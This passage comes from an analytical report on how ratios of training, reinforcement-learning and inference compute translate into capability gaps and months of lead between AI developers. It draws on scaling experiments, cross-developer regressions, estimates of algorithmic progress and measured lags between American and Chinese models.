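The estimate of a million-fold increase in RL compute depends heavily on the assumption that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute matches a hundredfold increase in training compute. That 1,000 is the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks. Jones's rate of 15-fold inference for tenfold training gives 225-fold inference for hundredfold training, and squaring that gives about 50,000-fold RL.

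Ord's argument about total compute depends less on the exact rates. Developers' early gains from RL took little extra compute because they had started with so little RL. If o1's RL added 1% to pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL for o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had reached that point.

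One commenter on the forum version of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argued that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 even when both have huge inference budgets, so no amount of inference can make up the difference. Ord agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer reasoning (about 30 times longer in the o1 case) and said that most of its benefit came from this. But he objected that a developer then has to spend compute twice, once in training and again every time somebody uses the model. If both are right, RL and inference are partly complements, and an exchange rate between them holds only within the range of reasoning lengths that the model can already use.

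Another commenter disputed the slope. RL yields far less information per FLOP than pre-training, because the model may work through thousands of tokens to learn only whether it succeeded. A constant difference in efficiency shifts a curve on a logarithmic scale without flattening it, so the slope falls only if the difference grows, as it does when attempts get longer. Ord accepted this and noted that attempts lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during the training of DeepSeek's R1. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training, where Ord had estimated three times as many. On that guess, a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute is equivalent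 to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, compared with a millionfold increase on Ord's estimate.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data and that OpenAI had little reason to make its early RL efficient while it cost so little. It also cites an experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. If OpenAI's slope doubled, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference on the AIME, and Ord's 10,000 would become 100.

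### What controlled experiments found

That experiment comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study RL on maths problems that a computer can mark. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the score before RL, A the ceiling, C the RL compute, C_mid the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. With B set to 1 for simplicity, a run at C_mid gets 50% of the possible gain, a run ten times larger gets 91%, and one a hundred times larger gets 99%. The same tenfold advantage is worth 41 points of the gain at one stage and 8 at the next.

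When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, the curve accurately predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, doing the last step of the model's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A follower with a better recipe could therefore stay ahead of a leader with any amount of RL compute, at least on that kind of problem. But once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely moved the ceiling.

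A larger starting model helped more than most of these choices. Meta's Llama 4 Scout passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learned more from each unit of RL compute, in tests of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The advantage faded among the largest models. The 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion-parameter one early in training because it could take more steps with the same compute.

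The cleanest test of how pre-training and RL interact used chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to teach a range of them to solve puzzles. Over the range they could afford, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the puzzle score:

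score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference),

where f falls as loss rises, and the slope g grows with the amount of pre-training text. Pre-training pays twice in this formula, by raising the starting point and by making later RL more productive. Two developers with equal RL budgets would get different gains from them, and the one that had pre-trained more would get the larger gain. An exchange rate between the two stages is then a local price that depends on how much of each a developer has already bought.

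Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pre-training. As the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%, and their formula puts it at about 20% to 28% for models of 50 to 680 million parameters. A smaller test on maths, with a 1-billion-parameter language model, showed the same dependence on pre-training. However, these experiments all used less than 10^21 FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than a frontier run, and a formula that adds a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute must fail near the top of Khatri and colleagues' curve. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, also gives pre-training the largest share when a developer divides compute among pre-training, supervised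 fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and RL.

### How developers now split their compute

Developers seem to have gone well past these shares. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026, without giving a source, that RL and related methods use more than half of American developers' compute, up from 5% in early 2024. Other reports are consistent with this growth. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pre-training. In February 2026, Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* quoted a manager at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, as saying that over half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers only one vendor's work, and the vendor benefits if customers believe in the trend.

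The reported split is surprising under a simple model in which score rises with the logarithm of each kind of compute. The best split is then proportional to the two slopes, because at that point moving compute from one to the other no longer raises the score. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in pre-training adds three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, so RL should get a quarter of the training budget. If pre-training adds only 1.5 to 2 times as much, RL's share should be 40% to 33%. RL should get more than half only if its slope is steeper.

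So either RL works better than these estimates suggest, or it gives developers something that the benchmarks behind the estimates don't measure. One of Ord's commenters argued for the second explanation, saying that training on particular tasks, such as operating a piece of software, gives models skills that internet text can't teach. The commenter also argued that suitable text may run out when pre-training reaches 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The figure reported in the press could also include RL experiments that never led to a released model.

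In early 2024, when RL took 5% of a model's training compute, the total was nearly the same as the pre-training compute, and an analyst could use either. When RL takes half, the total is twice the pre-training compute, and models with the same total can be trained very differently. Suppose two developers each train with 10^26 FLOP, one giving RL 10% and the other 50%. The first has 1.8 times the pre-training compute and the second has five times the RL compute. At Ord's rates, five times the RL compute is worth 1.7 times the pre-training compute, so the first developer is very slightly ahead. If RL needs only twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same gain, five times the RL compute is worth 2.2 times the pre-training compute, and the second developer leads. The gap is small in both cases, so an analyst who knew only the totals would not be far wrong here.

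Estimates based only on pre-training compute can leave out capability gains from later training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all of its gains came from later training. If so, the ratio of pre-training compute between o1 and GPT-5 was one, and any conversion based on that ratio would have put the capability gap at zero.

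When Epoch AI converts FLOP into cost, it assumes that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because generating attempts leaves much of the chip idle. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. If a developer gave half of its chip time to RL, RL would then account for only a third of its training FLOP.

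Trailing developers may also split their compute differently. The founder of a company that builds RL tasks told Epoch AI that they rely more on supervised fine-tuning because large RL systems are hard to run. Distilling from a stronger model can also reduce the compute they need for RL.

### Ten times the inference compute

Suppose developers A and B have equal pre-training compute and have done the same RL, but A has ten times as much inference compute and uses all of it to let its model think longer about each task. The table uses each published rate to convert that advantage into an equivalent ratio of training compute, then converts the ratio into months with the growth rates used earlier.

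| Source of the rate | Inference that replaces 10× training | Training ratio equal to A's advantage | Lead at 5× yearly growth | Lead at 15× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 7.1 | 15 months | 9 months |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10–100× | 3.2–10 | 9–17 months | 5–10 months |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, code with ten permitted answers | 28× | 4.9 | 12 months | 7 months |
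| Villalobos and Atkinson, code with unlimited checking | 100× | 3.2 | 9 months | 5 months |
| Ord | 32× | 4.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 25× | 5.2 | 12 months | 7 months |

Most of the rates turn tenfold inference into a training ratio of about five, so an analyst who treated the two kinds of compute as equal would overstate A's lead by around five months if training compute grows fivefold a year. When answers are easy to check, a developer can keep substituting inference for training much further, up to a million-fold increase in inference, but the rate doesn't improve. To match A through RL instead, B would need a hundredfold increase in RL compute at Ord's rate, which would multiply its total training compute by about 50 if RL already took up half of it.

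A's lead in months disappears if A uses its inference compute to serve ten times as many customers as B. Each customer then gets the same amount of thinking as B's customers, and the models perform equally well on any one task. A could still concentrate its chips on a few important uses, such as its own research.

B's disadvantage also shrinks with time. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost a third as much, which is a fall of about fivefold a year. If B can spend a tenth as much as A per task, it would reach A's present capability in 12 to 17 months at Epoch AI's estimated rates. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates for another index, 27- to 73-fold a year, would shorten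 that to six to eight months. These estimates track prices, so they reflect cheaper chips as well as better models. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in use.

Ord expects the burden of inference costs to last because the frontier keeps moving to tasks that need more inference. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and if a new generation needed 1,000 times the inference, the same use would cost $1,000 a day. At the rates of decline Epoch AI reports, costs would take three to four years to fall a thousandfold. B can therefore afford past frontier capabilities fairly soon, but A keeps its advantage at levels of inference that only A can afford.

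### Where the exchange stops

Every measured trade between kinds of compute has a limit. In Hex, the limit was a search of one position. Among language models, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period he studied, and the score at which they levelled off rose with training compute.

It also varies between tests of the same models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and trained the larger one with nine times the compute. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra thinking helps a small model mainly on tasks already within its reach. If so, it would help a follower least on the tasks where the leader is furthest ahead.

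The tightest limit on replacing training compute with inference is the ability to check answers. A hundred attempts at a program are useful because a test can pick out the one that works. AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, kept improving with more attempts when it needed only one of them to be right. When it could submit only ten, it had to guess which were best, and its performance levelled off. In that setting, extra inference could replace only about a tenfold increase in training compute, compared with a thousandfold increase when every attempt could be checked.

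*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical case and concludes that, when another model judges the answers, extra inference beats extra training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. RL also needs a reliable grader to decide which attempts to reward, and SemiAnalysis observes that o1's largest gains over GPT-4o came in fields with checkable answers. A tenfold advantage in inference compute should therefore help a lot in programming and formal mathematics, and much less in legal advice or business strategy, where it can take years to learn which answer was right.

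## Regressions of capability on training compute across models and developers

Controlled experiments leave out the differences between companies' training recipes, so some researchers study released models instead. They record each model's benchmark score, training compute, release date and developer, then run a *regression*, a statistical fit that estimates how the score changes with one factor while the others stay the same. For compute, this gives an estimate of the capability gap that a tenfold compute ratio produces, averaged over many developers.

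Three MIT researchers did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge across many subjects, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual,

where y is the score. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or *log-odds*, which straightens out the S-shaped curve that scores follow as compute grows. A model that answers half the questions correctly has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.69 doubles its odds and raises its score to 67%.

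The slope β is the increase in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. The period term has one value for each of three stretches of nine to twelve months and captures improvements in method that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual captures everything else, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

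The sample is less rich than its size suggests, because most of the models take their compute figures from only 211 base models.

### The gain from ten times the compute

The MIT team ran the regression on all the models, then on only those from ten major developers. It also split this second group in half by training compute and ran the regression on each half. The last column is calculated from the slopes.

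| Models | Number | Log-odds added by tenfold compute | Leader's score when a follower with a tenth of the compute scores 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 61% |

The slope among the larger models is less than half the slope among the smaller ones. Returns to compute may diminish, at least on this test. But random errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and those figures are least reliable for the largest models, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish them. For 16 models, the team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The regression can't separate the two explanations. For rivals near the frontier, 0.47 is the safer figure, and a tenfold compute advantage is then worth about 11 points on the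 test instead of 19.

The team also estimated that compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds across all the models and 45% across those from major developers. The identity of the developer explains 14% to 18%, and shared progress much less. The remaining variation, 47% among all the models and 36% among those from major developers, comes from differences between individual models that the other factors in the equation don't explain.

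### Skilled companies and lucky models

A developer's effect can be restated as a multiple of compute, meaning how many times more compute a typical small developer would need for the same score. These multiples follow from the regression's coefficients:

| Developer | Compute multiple | Clearly different from a small developer? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |
| Meta | 4.8 | Borderline |
| Google | 6.2 | Yes |
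| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | No |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | No |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 62 | Yes |

The multiples are least certain for the most important frontier companies. OpenAI's 95% range is about 0.2 to 550, even assuming the slope for compute is exactly right. Microsoft and Nvidia top the table, although neither had the best model of the period. The team found weak evidence, not statistically significant, that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently.

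DeepSeek's place at the bottom seems to be an artefact of how its training compute was estimated. The MIT team's figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI counted only the active parameters and estimated 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less. Overstating compute makes a model look inefficient, so the regression probably underrates DeepSeek and any other developer whose models use only some of their parameters for each token.

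Differences between models from the same developer are also large. After the regression accounts for compute, date and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile needs 41 times less compute than one at the 10th percentile to get the same score. On MATH level 5, the set of hard maths problems, the difference is 186-fold. This wider spread suggests that some developers trained specifically for such problems, which appears as efficiency in a regression.

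### How much of frontier progress comes from compute

The main claim of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate comes from comparing the best models in the first and last periods of the paper's data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The scores differ by 2.5 log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's weak performance for its size subtracted 1.3.

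Both ends of this comparison are doubtful. Llama 2 70B was not the frontier model in 2023, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before it, and GPT-4 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. The compute estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, may be too high. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, a record run in early 2025 would have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the estimate is eight times too high, the capability expected from GPT-4.5's compute would be about 0.7 log-odds too high, which would account for about half of the model's apparent weakness.

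The team repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best recent model, and compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 log-odds. But this check depends on the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds that separate DeepSeek-V3 from Llama 2. Compute may still be the largest contributor, but this check is weak evidence for that.

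Even if the claim is true, it is little help in comparing two rivals at the same date. Compute is the main factor in the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 because it rose 5,000-fold in the team's data. At the average slope, a developer with ten times its rival's compute gains 0.79 log-odds, and the rival would cancel that gain if its recipe were ten times better.

### Estimating how fast methods improve

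The regression's period terms imply that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as productive between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. The regression places all of that gain between the first and second periods, which is hard to believe when the field was changing so quickly. The estimate also depends on the slope for compute. The same calculation gives 51-fold with the coefficients for the larger half of major developers' models and 2.2-fold with those for all major developers.

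The two results are linked because the regression treats any improvement that compute and developer don't explain as better methods. If compute gets less credit, methods get more. Ho and colleagues tried to solve this problem by measuring the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. They assumed

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability on the scale that preceded the ECI, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The slope k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and averages 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 5.9, which is the source of the sixfold figure for yearly algorithmic progress.

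The estimates differ across the three model families. The slope is 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which imply fourfold and twentyfold progress a year, respectively. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so low, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, they estimated ninefold progress a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

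*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It takes a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracks the least training compute with which any model had reached each level. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels. An average weighted by the researcher's judgement of which levels were most reliable gave about 60-fold. As a check, the paper compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the compute.

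One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, models whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, the next one to reach it looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. The researcher removed both models and found that the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

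The critic's other objections were harder to answer. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Many reason at length, so they replace training compute with inference compute that the calculation leaves out. The researcher accepted that benchmark training was a limitation but thought inference cost mattered little, because even long reasoning costs little per task. The critic replied that the cost does matter for the work people now pay models to do.

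The researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance of a rate between 2-fold and 200-fold. The critic, using the same measure, forecast a drop of about 13-fold over the following year but warned that the measure exaggerates progress. These two figures are closer to each other than either is to the old threefold estimate, which came from pre-training alone. Ho and colleagues also tried this direct approach and got a median of about 10-fold, but they put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. The MIRI researcher objected that the method Ho and colleagues preferred depended on only 12 Llama models.

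MIRI's rate, unlike the other approach, measures *catch-up*, or how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Part of that gain comes from distillation, which is possible only after someone has built a stronger model. The rate is therefore reasonable for estimating when a follower with fixed compute will match the leader's current model, but it overstates how much the leader gains from better methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 15 months at sixfold progress a year, 10 months at 16-fold, and 7 months at 60-fold. The wait could be longer if the leader keeps its best models private.

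### ECI points for each tenfold increase

The growth of the ECI also gives a rough value for the slope. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. At the later rate, the frontier gains about 13 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about 14 points if it grows 12-fold.

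This estimate depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from better methods. The table assumes that physical compute grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises 15 points a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Growth of effective compute | ECI points per tenfold | Lead from a tenfold ratio with shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 15 | 12 months |
| 3× | 15× | 13 | 10 months |
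| 6× | 30× | 10 | 8 months |
| 20× | 100× | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 60× | 300× | 6 | 5 months |

The lead in the last column is the same one that dividing by growth rates gives, so the 13 points are not independent evidence for a ten-month lead. They can still be compared with the slopes measured within model families. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. On the ECI they score 150 and 130, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 24 ECI points. The average Llama slope converts to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, and the three families range from 7 to 11.

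The two slopes agree if methods improve about eight- or ninefold a year, which is well within Ho and colleagues' range. The slope may be lower for large models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text, so training compute rises in proportion to model size. The ECI scores are 115 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 125 for 70 billion and 128 for 405 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore about 10 points between the first two models and only 3.5 between the last two, although the uncertainty range for the smallest model's score alone is more than 20 points wide.

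The acceleration in 2024 is harder to explain. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year throughout, a tenfold increase was worth 7 points before April 2024 and 13 after. If a tenfold increase was always worth 7 points, effective compute must have grown about 150-fold a year after April 2024, which means methods improved 30-fold a year. Reasoning models probably brought a burst of progress, and newer benchmarks may have exaggerated it. For a tenfold compute ratio today, 9 to 13 points is a reasonable working estimate, or 7 to 10 months of lead at 15 points a year.

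### Whether trailing developers improve faster

The MIT regression gives each company one fixed efficiency for the whole period, so it cannot capture a follower that learns quickly and narrows its disadvantage. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks for this kind of catching up in ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For 12 developers and eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, it measures how far a developer's top model trailed the best rival and how much the developer's top rating rose when it replaced that model.

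A gap 10 points larger was associated with an improvement 4.8 points larger, after controlling for each developer's usual progress in the category and for the calendar quarter. The estimate barely changed when Raman and colleagues corrected for possible bias from models with unluckily low ratings, which look further behind and then seem to improve more. The effect was largest among weaker models.

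The field also drew closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. This suggests that a company's disadvantage may not be permanent, although the gaps may have narrowed only because voters find it harder to tell strong models apart.

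The result is little help in estimating how compute converts to capability, because Raman and colleagues had no compute data and can't tell whether the laggards bought more chips or learned better methods. Their estimate also mostly reflects developers improving most in their own weak categories, which isn't quite the same as weak developers gaining on strong ones. Some strengths and weaknesses do last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above its own general level in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

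### Why the measured slope may be wrong

Regressions need a compute figure for every model, and the leading companies have stopped disclosing theirs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That tenfold uncertainty is as large as the compute ratios that analysts want to convert. For Claude Opus 4.5, Epoch AI says only that training very likely took more than 10^25 FLOP. No public estimate for the closed models that lead in 2026 seems good enough to use in a regression.

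Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several earlier models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. A regression of scores on these estimates would partly recover the formula used to produce them, so the fit would look excellent without showing how compute affects capability.

Compute also rises with other things that improve models. Within one of the MIT study's periods, a later model tends to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope for compute absorbs some of the progress in methods. The study's estimates of developers' efficiency stayed similar with finer divisions of time and with a smooth trend, which deals with part of the problem. But companies with large budgets also hire the best researchers, buy better data and run more experiments, and the developer term removes only those advantages that stay constant. A follower that suddenly received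 ten times the chips might therefore gain less than the slope predicts.

Companies tend to release successful training runs and withhold disappointing ones. If large runs fail more often than small ones, regressions on released models overstate the value of compute. The MIT team also excluded ten reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use to answer. When it included them, the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress fell, though compute remained the largest factor. The slopes therefore describe models from before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

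### From the average to one pair of developers

The residuals matter more for a forecast about two particular companies than the exact slope. If the 41-fold spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles comes from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is a factor of 4.3 in compute. The difference between two models has a larger one, a factor of nearly eight, because both can be lucky or unlucky. That gives the chance that the model with more compute scores higher, assuming two equally skilled developers:

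| Compute ratio | Chance at the average slope (0.79) | Chance at the slope for larger models (0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 70% | 62% |
| 10 | 87% | 75% |
| 16 | 91% | 79% |

The last column assumes that larger models vary as much in log-odds as the other models, which may be too pessimistic. Even at the average slope, the size of the lead is uncertain. If the follower scores 50%, a leader with ten times the compute would score 69% on average, with an 80% range of 47% to 84%. If the follower's recipe is three times as efficient, the leader's chance of being ahead drops from 87% to about 70%.

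These odds apply to one model from each developer. Developers usually train several models and promote the best, which reduces the effect of luck, so comparisons of flagship models should be somewhat more reliable than the table suggests. An analyst can also improve on these average odds by looking at how the two companies' earlier models compared at known compute ratios.

The gap between two developers can differ substantially from the average trend, as it does for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI spent 1.25 times as much on compute as Anthropic in late 2026. At 9 to 13 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI should have been about one point ahead, but Anthropic's best model was five points ahead. The comparison is rough because the ratio compares compute spending rather than training runs, and Anthropic's model came out later. Taken at face value, the six-point difference from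 the prediction is equivalent to Anthropic having used three to five times as much compute as it did, which is well within the normal spread between two models.

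## Measured lags between American and Chinese models, against the lag that compute implies

Comparing American and Chinese developers is a better test of a conversion from compute ratio to months of lead than comparing two companies, either of which may have had a lucky training run. The compute ratio between the two countries' developers is large, both groups have released models regularly since 2023, and several organisations have measured the lag independently. The best-known estimate of the compute ratio implies a lag about twice as long as the measured one.

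### Dating a lag

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from an American developer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's ECI scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, between 5 and 8.4 months behind American models. It scored 151.6, while GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. An American developer therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model with a higher score, gives a lag of 5 months. Interpolating linearly between the two American scores gives 6.8 months.

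Kimi K2.6's score plausibly lies between 148.4 and 159.3. A score of 148.4 would mean a lag of a little over eight months, while 159.3 would put the model ahead of every American model then on general release. Any single lag is therefore very uncertain, and the seven-month average is more reliable than any of the individual lags it averages.

Revisions to the index's scores affect the measured lag much less than the choice of date does. Between two editions of the index, the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a December 2025 model, rose from 144.6 to 146.5. In both editions, the first American models to score higher were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, so the lag stayed at 7.5 months. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and counting from that date makes the lag more than 11 months.

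### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points.

These two averages don't seem to fit together. The frontier rises 14 to 15 points a year, so it should take between six and seven months to rise 8 points. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

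Both averages can be correct because the frontier rises in steps. Suppose a follower's best model scores 152, the leader passed that level four months ago, and the leader's best model now scores 156. The next day the leader releases a model that scores 160. The capability gap doubles from 4 points to 8, but the backward-looking lag, counted from when the leader passed 152, grows by only one day. A lag counted from the first better model also leaves out how far that model overshot the follower's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.9 points more than Kimi K2.6, which is about a month and a half of progress.

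Estimating the compute ratio from a gap in points can give a different answer than estimating it from a lag in months. At 9 to 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an 8-point gap implies a compute ratio of 4 to 8. At fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, a four-month lag implies a ratio of only 2.5.

### Other measurements in 2026

In spring 2026, DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were at most three months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran its own private tests and put the model about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in maths but fell short in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening,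 whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady. The Decoder says CAISI probably has a political agenda.

Most other estimates of the lag fall between four and eight months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

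The gap is much smaller in LM Arena votes. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464. Under the standard Elo formula, this 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web describes the lead as less than three percentage points, but that percentage is meaningless because the Arena scale has no true zero. Voters also find it hard to tell strong models apart, so a small Arena lead is compatible with a lag of many months on harder tests.

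Model rankings depend heavily on when an analyst checks them. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released better models.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, almost exactly the long-run average lag. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that 18-point gap comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

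### The 13 months that compute implies

The 16-fold compute ratio and 13-month lead that ChinaTalk uses come from the Institute for Progress. The ratio compares the leading companies on each side and includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute based the lead on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then used experiments with DeepSeek's R1 to estimate that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation.

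A sixteenfold compute ratio converts to a 13-month lead only if the assumed growth rate is about 13-fold a year, since 13^(13/12) is about 16. That is close to the fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute used earlier for shared methods, and far above the fivefold growth in training compute alone.

At 13-fold growth a year, the same formula converts the measured lag of 6.5 months into a compute ratio of four. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had a quarter of the Americans' compute. They actually have a sixteenth, so something else makes up the remaining factor of four. 80,000 Hours likewise compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

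The size of this unexplained gain depends on the divisor:

| Yearly growth used as the divisor | Lag implied by a 16-fold ratio | Ratio that matches a 6.5-month lag | Gain left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 21 months | 2.4 | 6.7× |
| 13× | 13 months | 4.0 | 4.0× |
| 15× | 12 months | 4.3 | 3.7× |
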